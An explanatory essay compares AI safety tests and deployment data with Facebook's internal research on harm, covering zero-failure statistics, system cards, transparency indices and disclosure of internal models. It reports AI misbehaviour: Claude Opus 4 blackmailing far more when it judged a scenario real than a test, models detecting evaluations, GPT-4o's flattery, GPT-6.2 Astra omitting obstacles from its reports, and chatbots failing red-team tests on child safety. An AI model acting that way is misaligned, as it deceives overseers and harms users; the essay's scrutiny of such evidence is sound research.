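| It happens outside the test | Likely, since experts could use the model the same way | Plausible, but the rate is unknown | Already happened |
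| Someone creates the conditions | Needs a skilled person who wants a weapon | Likely, since people give models hard tasks | Already happened |
| Safeguards fail | A separate question | A separate question, since the 48% was without them | Already happened |
| Someone is hurt | Needs a plan that works | Depends on what the model attacks | Already happened, if the message itself was the harm |

For unwanted sexual advances, there was little left to predict. For body image, the question of cause was still open.

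AI developers know that a test is only the first step in an argument about harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misaligned models into several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company could probably prevent the worst consequences of some kinds of failure.

The steps that lead to an injury may be related, so it would be a mistake to assign each one a small probability and multiply them as if they were independent. For example, someone skilled enough to use a model's advice on biology may also be better than average at getting around its safeguards. But if any step is completely blocked, the injury doesn't happen, however alarming the test result was.

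A test result is therefore evidence of risk rather than evidence of harm, such as a survey of people who have been harassed. On its own, it would not support a claim like the first of the five about Facebook, that the company had evidence its products harmed people. But it could still be something the public should know. A carmaker could hardly justify hiding a crash test in which the fuel tank burst on the grounds that no one was hurt.

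However, AI developers have had only a few years to compare their safety tests with real harm, whereas carmakers have had decades to do this with crash tests. AI products also change every few months. AI safety test results therefore deserve wider margins of error, and the true risk could be higher or lower than a test suggests.

### No failures in 1,000 runs

Suppose a developer runs a test 1,000 times and the model never fails. If the runs are independent and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately this bound.

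Suppose customers use the model in similar ways 10 million times. A failure rate of 0.3% would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number could be zero, because the developer can't tell from the test whether the model never fails or fails once in every 5,000 uses. The developer would need about 30 million runs without a failure to lower the upper bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses.

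This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test resembles real use. Haiku 4.5's suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, so 1,000 runs of it would provide much less information than 1,000 different situations. The number of failures could exceed 30,000 if customers put the model in situations the test never covered, or be far lower if the test was full of situations that encourage misbehavior but that customers rarely create.

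OpenAI similarly wrote in an update to the GPT-6 Astra system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card also has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal Codex traffic. Building tests from real work should make it more reasonable to assume that they resemble real use, at least for the kind of work OpenAI's staff do.

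The percentages in Facebook's surveys don't depend on such a forecast, because they describe people who say they have already been affected. In Instagram's 2021 survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week. If 1,000 girls had answered, to use the number from the AI example, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so roughly 246,000 to 302,000 of a million similar girls would have felt worse that week. The survey could still be wrong because of who answered or how they understood the question. The 30,000 in the AI example, by contrast, are failures that might happen, and many of them might hurt nobody.

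### When the model recognises the test

*Agentic Misalignment* also includes an early measurement of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was in a test.

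The gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model can look much safer in a test than it would be in use. The researchers did not randomly assign the model's beliefs, so something in its reasoning might have led to both the belief and the blackmail. Facebook had the same difficulty when it matched survey answers to usage records.

By the autumn of 2025, models were saying, unprompted, that they thought they were being tested. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, and had told safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

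A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic now looks for signs of this in the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

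Recognising a test could make a model more careful, or it could make the model treat the exchange as a game and behave worse than it would with a real person, so the 43% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was faking good behaviour 43% of the time. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. This is a serious gap, because readers can't tell from the 43% alone how far to adjust the other results. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to point out a suspected test but asks it to behave as if the consequences may be real. If the model did so reliably, its awareness of being tested would matter much less.

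OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was under evaluation, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most worrying behaviours before release "remains challenging".

Other flaws make models look more dangerous than they are. A test scenario that leaves a model almost no acceptable option will produce more bad behaviour than ordinary use. A model that has seen a test's answers in training will look more capable than it is. Developers sometimes overestimate a model's abilities on purpose. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success on some biology tests because it wants an upper bound on what the model could do. Tests can also underestimate a model. The teams working with Mythos 5.2 had trouble with the software around the model, and someone with better tools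 might have got more out of it.

Meta made a comparable complaint about Project Mercury, its deactivation study, saying that participants' expectations had biased the result. AI researchers can make a scenario more realistic and rerun it on a model that has no memory of the last attempt, whereas a human volunteer would remember it. But Anthropic's newer models have been recognising tests more often, and there is no reason to think that volunteers are likewise getting better at guessing a study's purpose.

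### Safety outside the model

Even a perfectly realistic test of a model would leave out much of what determines harm, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). In their example, someone asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the text may be the same for both. The danger comes from the link or attachment that the fraudster adds, and email providers already scan for those. They conclude that much of the defence against misuse has to come from outside the model.

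Facebook's research found that nearly all unwanted sexual advances on Instagram came from strangers, so the harm depended on who could message whom and on how the company handled reports. Testing the app's software without users would have missed most of this. Similarly, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but a member of the public should get more help with a dangerous experiment from one than from the other.

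The usual reply is that some harms are too grave for a company to wait and see what happens. If a chatbot writes fraudulent emails, its developer can study complaints, improve its safeguards and help email providers block the messages, though some people will lose money in the meantime. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the epidemic could be the first clear evidence of the danger after release, and withdrawing the model would not stop it.

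This is a good reason to test models before release, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They saw adversarial testing as a useful early warning of what attackers might soon be able to do, and they weren't proposing that companies wait for victims. The disagreement is mainly about how much protection defences outside the model can provide. Email filters are cheap and check millions of messages a day, and a few misses are tolerable. A defence against a new pathogen may have only one chance to work, so it makes sense to rely more on the model and the company that controls it.

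### Warnings that companies act on

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early warning that led to a change. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological disasters, got access to several versions of the model on 26 October. In one early version, OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that screen for dangerous biology. This version rarely refused when SecureBio asked for help with evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier models in the same set-up.

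SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without classifiers now refused every request on that test. The public release followed on 17 November.

Nobody can identify a person whom this change protected, and there may never be one, because the versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests all along. The change would matter only if someone got past the classifiers and the model itself was the only remaining safeguard. It was still worth making as a backup in case the classifiers fail.

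A warning that prevented a disaster leaves the same record as a false alarm: a worrying result, a change to the product and no victims. People who thought the danger was exaggerated and a developer that says it prevented harm can therefore both cite the lack of victims. A more useful check is whether the dangerous behaviour disappeared when someone repeated the test, and whether it also disappeared in tests that the developer had not seen.

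A company can test whether a safeguard reduces a common harm by withholding it from some users and comparing them with everyone else, as Instagram did with its well-being changes. An AI developer could try this with a safeguard against rude or careless answers. It could not responsibly remove its protections against biological weapons for a million randomly chosen users, and so few people attempt to make such weapons that the experiment would probably reveal nothing.

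After the leak, Facebook postponed its version of Instagram for children, so nobody can count the children it would have hurt or helped. The studies that made Facebook notorious were about a product that stayed on the market, and its users could describe what had happened to them. If an AI developer ignores a warning and people get hurt, its case could eventually look much the same. If the developer acts in time, the public may see only the test result, and only if someone publishes it.

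## Do AI developers also hold evidence of the kind Facebook held?

More than a billion people use AI products. Developers keep records of what users type, what the model answers and any ratings users give those answers. These records, along with surveys of users, make up a developer's deployment data, which resembles the data Facebook's researchers had. AI developers therefore have some evidence of what happens after a release, as well as test results from before it. But their published studies describe users' conversations much better than users' lives.

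### The flattering update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it after four days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

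The cause was probably a change in training. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are scored, and it learns to write more of what scores well. For this update OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this score, together with other changes that had each looked harmless, weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

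OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new version's behaviour before the launch:

- Its offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts and no customers, "generally looked good".
- In an A/B test, a small number of real users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert staff who spent time talking to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

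None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and some researchers were studying emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI's measurements favored the update, but a few people were uneasy about it. The company launched it because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

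OpenAI's A/B test is the evidence here most like Facebook's research, because it was an experiment on customers using a real product. But when Instagram hid like counts from some users, its researchers asked people how they felt, while OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These measures can show that people enjoyed the new version, but not that it was good for them, since flattery, for example, can please people without doing them any good.

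The episode is poor evidence of concealment. Before the launch, OpenAI had a vague warning from its testers and no finding of harm. A week after the rollout, it published a detailed account that included the testers' doubts. It would have had trouble hiding the problem anyway, because users could see the flattery in ChatGPT's replies, while Instagram users had no way to see Facebook's survey results.

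An earlier warning is harder to assess. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025. The senders felt that ChatGPT knew them better than any human did, and believed it was revealing deep truths about the cosmos. The April update didn't exist yet, so it can't have caused those conversations, and withdrawing it may have done little for people like them.

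### Conversations that users rate highly

Anthropic has published better evidence that users' ratings can reward the wrong thing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential". By this they mean a risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or act against their own values.

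The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude had agreed that a user was the target of an elaborate surveillance plot. Milder cases were much more common in some areas of life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some type of moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

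Most of this is still evidence of risk rather than harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next, though users sometimes told Claude. 0.048% of conversations contained signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Another 0.018% showed signs that people had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

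This evidence is much closer to Facebook's than a test set in a fictional company, because real people are describing things that have already happened to them. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. But the percentages depend on an AI model's ratings of the conversations. More than 95% of those ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is a lenient standard because one level separates "moderate" from "severe".

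Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were also above average where someone seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because people don't know when they have been misled. These ratings fit OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o, but they don't prove that Anthropic's training has the same fault. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, and found that it didn't strongly favour disempowering answers but didn't reliably discourage them either.

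Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They couldn't determine why. The rise was gradual, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. As models get better at basic tasks, fewer people complain about failures in those tasks, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings.

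A critic of Anthropic could have used that trend much as reporters used Facebook's slides. At least in this case, though, the developer's own researchers published the uncomfortable evidence from its customers. They also named the two models and posted the prompts they had used so that other companies could repeat the work.

### How many users are in crisis?

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. The company defined the warning signs with help from clinicians and looked for them in real conversations. It also reported how much less often an updated version of GPT-5 broke OpenAI's guidelines, both in real use and on a set of difficult test conversations.

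| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in bad replies, real use | Fall in bad replies, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 89% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 61% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the test scores. On psychosis and mania, for example, the share of replies that met the guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so the share that did not meet them fell from 73% to 8%.

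Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. At that size, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million, with some people in more than one group. These numbers are rough because even a small rate of false positives could change them substantially. If 7 in every 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania and OpenAI's method finds them all, wrongly flagging just 7 in 10,000 of the other users would double the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved.

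A bigger limitation is that the percentages don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Someone may talk to a chatbot about suicide because they were already suicidal, and the conversation might help them, make things worse or do neither. Facebook's surveys at least asked teenagers whether Instagram had made their problems better or worse, however unreliable the answers were. OpenAI measured how many people in distress were talking to ChatGPT and whether its replies followed OpenAI's guidelines. The fall in bad replies is good news if the guidelines are right, but the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

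The table does offer an unusual check on safety tests, because OpenAI measured the same update before and after it reached customers. The hard tests showed a larger improvement than real use did for two of the three problems, and a slightly smaller one for the third. They are therefore useful for predicting the direction of change but unreliable for predicting its size.

Platformer credited OpenAI for publishing the research and hoped for updated figures within six months to a year. A second set would be more informative than the first, because one estimate can't show whether fewer people are having dangerous conversations.

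Researchers outside the companies have to start from reports of harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, some of them second-hand, collected through a survey. Nearly 45% described a suspected first episode of mental illness, and about a third mentioned an earlier episode. Four mentioned a death by suicide. In the reports that gave a date, the problems had mostly begun between April and September 2025, which overlaps with the rise Anthropic saw in its own data.

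These reports describe what happened to each person, which OpenAI's percentages do not. But people chose whether to answer the survey, so nobody can work out from 185 reports how common such cases are. News coverage in 2025 might also have prompted people to connect an illness with a chatbot. A good study would need both the total number of users, which OpenAI has, and the outcomes, some of which the outside researchers have.

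### Loneliness and heavy use

OpenAI came closer to such a study when it worked with the MIT Media Lab. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the project to a voice feature from May 2024 that sighed, paused for breath and flirted during its public demonstration. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined records, surveys and an experiment, the same three methods Facebook had used.

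They first ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness or affection. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature rarely or never showed any given sign, but for a few, some signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group, just as one across all Instagram users would hide the teenagers with the most serious problems.

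The researchers also used Facebook's matched-survey method, on a much smaller scale. They received 4,076 survey responses and could match around 400 people's answers to the classifiers' results. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend were more likely to express affection or seek support in their conversations.

For the experiment, the team recruited 2,539 adults and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or topics of their choice. By the end, participants on average felt less lonely but socialised less. Those who had spent the most time with ChatGPT reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people.

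Lonely people may have chosen to spend more time with the chatbot, so this finding doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and the topic at random, but participants decided for themselves how much extra time to spend. The randomized comparison produced a less alarming result. People using either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than those using text, once the researchers adjusted for time spent.

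The experiment also had no group that stayed off ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Allcott and colleagues answered that question for Facebook by paying some users to leave. The same design might work for chatbots, though participants could switch to a rival chatbot, as people who left Instagram switched to other apps.

### Meta's tests of its own chatbots

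Meta makes AI chatbots as well as social networks, and one of its internal safety tests became public in February 2026, in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general over harm to children on Meta's platforms. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified for the state about a Meta report on the test, dated 6 June 2025. The test was a red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers.

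Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) first reported the tests of an unreleased Meta chatbot. The chatbot failed 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation, 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm, and 63.6% of those in a group covering sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* describes the failures as violations of Meta's content policies.

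The testers got these shocking rates by trying to provoke violations, so the rates don't measure the share of children's conversations that went wrong. The number of children affected by the weak safeguards depends on whether any children could use the product.

Meta and McCoy disagreed about whether the tested chatbot had been released. Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman, wrote on X that after the tests revealed concerns "we did not launch this product", and that this was the reason for testing. McCoy testified that the report showed "outcomes of the product when it was deployed". If Stone is right, the tests served their purpose, and the case resembles OpenAI's repair of the early GPT-6.2 Astra version that failed SecureBio's biology test. If McCoy is right, Meta had written evidence that a chatbot already in use was failing on some of the most serious risks to children, and the case closely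 resembles the Facebook Papers.

Both statements could be partly true. Meta launched AI Studio, a tool for building custom chatbots, in July 2024, eleven months before the report. It could have cancelled one new product while teenagers went on using older chatbots with similar weaknesses. To find out, someone would have to compare the model and safeguards that were tested with those teenagers were using at the time.

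Meta's reply also covers only the cancelled product. *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports McCoy's testimony that, according to internal documents, the company had released chatbot features without testing them properly. A month earlier, the state had made other internal documents public. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* recounts the allegation that Zuckerberg let minors use AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to some of its AI characters.

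The June 2025 report therefore has features of both kinds of evidence. It records a model's answers to testers and doesn't document injuries to users, which is typical of AI safety testing. But its history is more like that of Facebook's research, because it stayed inside the company for eight months until a lawsuit made it public. Meta had less reason to publish results for a product it had cancelled, but they could still have helped parents judge its other chatbots or helped rivals avoid the same failures.

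Meta also collected evidence about its rivals' products. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, summarising a WIRED investigation, reports that contractors posed as minors and sent these chatbots more than 45,000 prompts in one round of testing in August 2025, many written from the point of view of a child in crisis. Meta called this standard safety testing, while Character.AI said it broke its terms of service. The tests show that an outsider with enough money can test a released chatbot, which Haugen said no outsider could do with Facebook's feed. Because the contractors were only posing as minors, the tests can't show what a real child did after such a conversation.

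Some of the clearest recent evidence from a released AI product comes from Meta's employees. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that people have downloaded the company's Muse agent more than 10 million times since its launch in September 2026. In internal posts that Reuters reviewed, staff who used Muse described receiving messages that seemed meant for other people. One man was getting fishing weather from Muse when it also gave him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the accounts belonged to someone else.

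If he was right, that is a harm in itself, like an unwanted sexual message on Instagram. But Muse has also made up information about purchases, so it may have invented the balances. Another employee was alarmed when Muse reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. That is a more likely explanation than broken encryption, but it is still worrying.

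Meta can check its records to find out whether those balances belonged to anyone and, if so, to whom. Outsiders know about the problem only because someone showed the posts to a reporter. In this respect, the case is a small version of the Facebook Papers, involving a frontier AI product from the same company.

### Few papers on products in use

The published studies of ChatGPT and Claude may or may not be typical of what developers release. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what developers publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories, such as alignment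 and testing. They adjusted most counts for authorship, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

The companies' safety work focused mostly on models before release. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words about risks in everyday use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and made-up facts. Only 67 corporate papers matched, about 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI. Six of the 67 concerned behavioural problems such as sycophancy or persuasion, and none dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

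The universities did little better, at 6%, but they have a better excuse because they don't have the companies' records. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial and legal reasons not to study these risks in public, and recommend giving outside researchers access to the data.

The 4% is a rough measure. A keyword search finds papers on a topic whether or not they study a product in use, so it would count a laboratory test for made-up facts. It also misses papers that use other words. The abstract of the OpenAI and MIT study uses none of the keywords, so the search would probably have missed one of the most relevant papers a developer has written. Anthropic's study came out in 2026, after the period the researchers covered. They also left out system cards and did not collect papers from Meta's own website.

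The main problem with counting publications is that the count leaves out what a company has found but not published. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI mentions internal research on emotional reliance that was not yet part of its launch process. A search of published papers might have missed that research, just as a similar search of Facebook's publications in 2020 would have missed the Instagram surveys that Haugen later copied. A shortage of papers could mean that developers have barely studied their users, or that they have studied them closely and kept the results private.

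## Does publishing system cards remove the problem of concealment?

AI developers publish much of the bad news about their models in system cards, which Strauss and colleagues excluded from their count of research papers. These cards are the best reason to think AI developers differ from Facebook, whose findings reached the public through a leak. But each developer decides what goes into its own cards, and social media companies have left a lot out of their annual safety reports.

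### Bad news without a leak

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

The June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covers a subject closer to Facebook's. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged regressions on suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. In one entry in the card's log of corrections, Anthropic also admitted that it had described a change to a benchmark's grading that it hadn't yet made when it ran the tests.

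In April, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the card, Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far but also said that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

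OpenAI makes similar admissions, including that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. System cards have also become long. Mowshowitz has reviewed so many that he limited his review of the Mythos 5.2 card to what was new, and he still had to cover biological threats, hacking, influence campaigns and the model's own welfare.

If Facebook had published a system card for Instagram in 2020, nobody could have accused it of concealing the findings in it. Parents would have read that 37% of teenage girls often felt worse about their looks because of other people's posts. Senators would not have needed to ask for the research in August 2021, and anyone could have compared the company's reassurances with its data.

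This is a real difference, and it would be unfair to dismiss the cards as public relations. But a card can admit many problems and still omit others, and even the numbers it publishes can be incomplete. For example, cheema found that Anthropic's figure of 43% for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 excludes any transcript in which the model recognised a test but this had no visible effect on its behaviour. The model may therefore have recognised tests more often than the figure suggests, and cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how often.

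### What the cards leave out

The broadest check on what developers publish is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

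Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies they hadn't scored before, including two from China. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but did not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, compared with 5 for Anthropic and 6 for Google.

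For the comparison with Facebook, the scores on individual topics matter more than the average. Companies were most open about their tests of what models can do and what risks they pose, which they usually disclosed. They were much less open about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how the models affect society. Facebook mostly didn't have evidence comparable to those tests. The research it hid was about use and effects, which are among the topics AI developers disclose least.

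Companies often published too little detail about their tests for anyone else to repeat them, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

A company can score low without hiding a frightening result. For example, it may keep its computing power secret from rivals, which leaves no user worse off. The scores may also change in the next edition. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) based its scores on models including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and developers have since replaced all of these.

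Developers sometimes publish the whole document late or not at all. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked about its public promises to publish them. Both cases show that a developer can skip or delay a voluntary card, though neither shows that the company was hiding a bad result. A late card is also less useful because people start using the model before they can read about its risks.

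### "Low" and "very low"

A system card can report a result in full and still leave readers unsure whether it is bad enough to matter. That depends on what the developer has promised to do about bad results. Most large developers set out these promises in a separate policy called a safety framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would score 54%, so much higher scores are achievable, though Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry.

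Many of the commitments were vague. Companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of one system card from "low" alignment risk to "very low", to match the body of the card. In September, it raised its assessment from "very low" to "low". That was an important admission, but a reader can't tell from the words alone how much the risk had grown, or how much further it would have to grow before Anthropic held back a model.

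Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody had yet identified. A card can't include a result for a test the developer never ran. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so even a card that concealed nothing would have had no score for it.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Still, outsiders can't hold a developer to a standard it hasn't written down.

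### Models without a card

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one. Developers use these internal models to write code, run experiments and produce training data, and a misaligned model doing that work could corrupt its successors.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular reports on internally deployed models. Its definition covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible, because a model with access to the company's training systems poses risks that it doesn't pose in a customer's browser.

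They suggest that developers report on the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. If a developer will answer only a few questions, they would start with these:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

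The answer to the last question would be especially informative. If experts review nearly every change, a misaligned model would have to get its sabotage past them, but if they review very few, the company is relying heavily on the model's good behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to system cards, because internal work continues between releases. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside experts would get the sensitive details.

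Anthropic has already shown that some of this is feasible. It published test results for Mythos that showed a large jump in hacking ability before releasing the model. It also disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely inside the company.

However, a report on an internal model is hard to check, since outsiders can't buy access and try the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published report leaves a record that regulators can use if it proves false. Regulators can't use that record, though, until someone discovers that the report is false. Facebook's answers to the senators were also on the record, and only a leak showed what the company had left out.

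### Facebook's other reports

Facebook was already publishing transparency reports when Haugen copied its research. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) traces the practice to 2010, when Google began reporting government requests for user data and content removal. Many companies, including Facebook, followed after Edward Snowden disclosed government surveillance in 2013. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports, which also came to cover how platforms enforced their own rules.

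Companies could choose what to count and how, so they could report "only on matters advantageous to them". Outsiders rarely had enough access to check the numbers. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that AI developers should all report on the same list of topics, written by someone other than the developers.

The history of these reports suggests that regular publication does not rule out concealment. Facebook published a great deal about the posts it removed but kept its research on teenagers' feelings to itself. Even if the reports were accurate in every detail, they did not include what parents most wanted to know.

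### EU risk reports and American court documents

The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to publish a yearly systemic risk assessment that covers risks to minors and mental health and describes the company's safeguards. American lawsuits have also forced some of the same companies to hand over internal documents in discovery. Researchers can therefore compare what a platform publishes about its safeguards with what its own staff measured.

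Chapman and Steinberg, of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, made this comparison for Meta and TikTok in *Measuring Risk* (2026). They read the two companies' 2025 EU reports alongside court filings and experts' reports, many of which reproduce internal slides and messages.

Their main finding is that the EU reports list safety tools without showing whether the tools work. For example, Meta's reports describe Family Center, a feature that lets parents supervise their teenagers, but don't include how many parents use it. According to the court documents, 0.38% of young American Instagram users were supervised this way in March 2025. On Facebook, the figure was 0.15% of minors.

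TikTok's report includes some numbers, such as the 2,619,937 people in the EU who had filtered out particular words or hashtags, but a reader can't tell whether that is a success or a failure. The company's internal figures are more informative. Among users of all ages, only about 1.5% had turned on screen-time breaks, and between 0.7% and 1.8% had turned on sleep reminders. According to one internal document, 0.62% of minors had turned on "take a break" videos.

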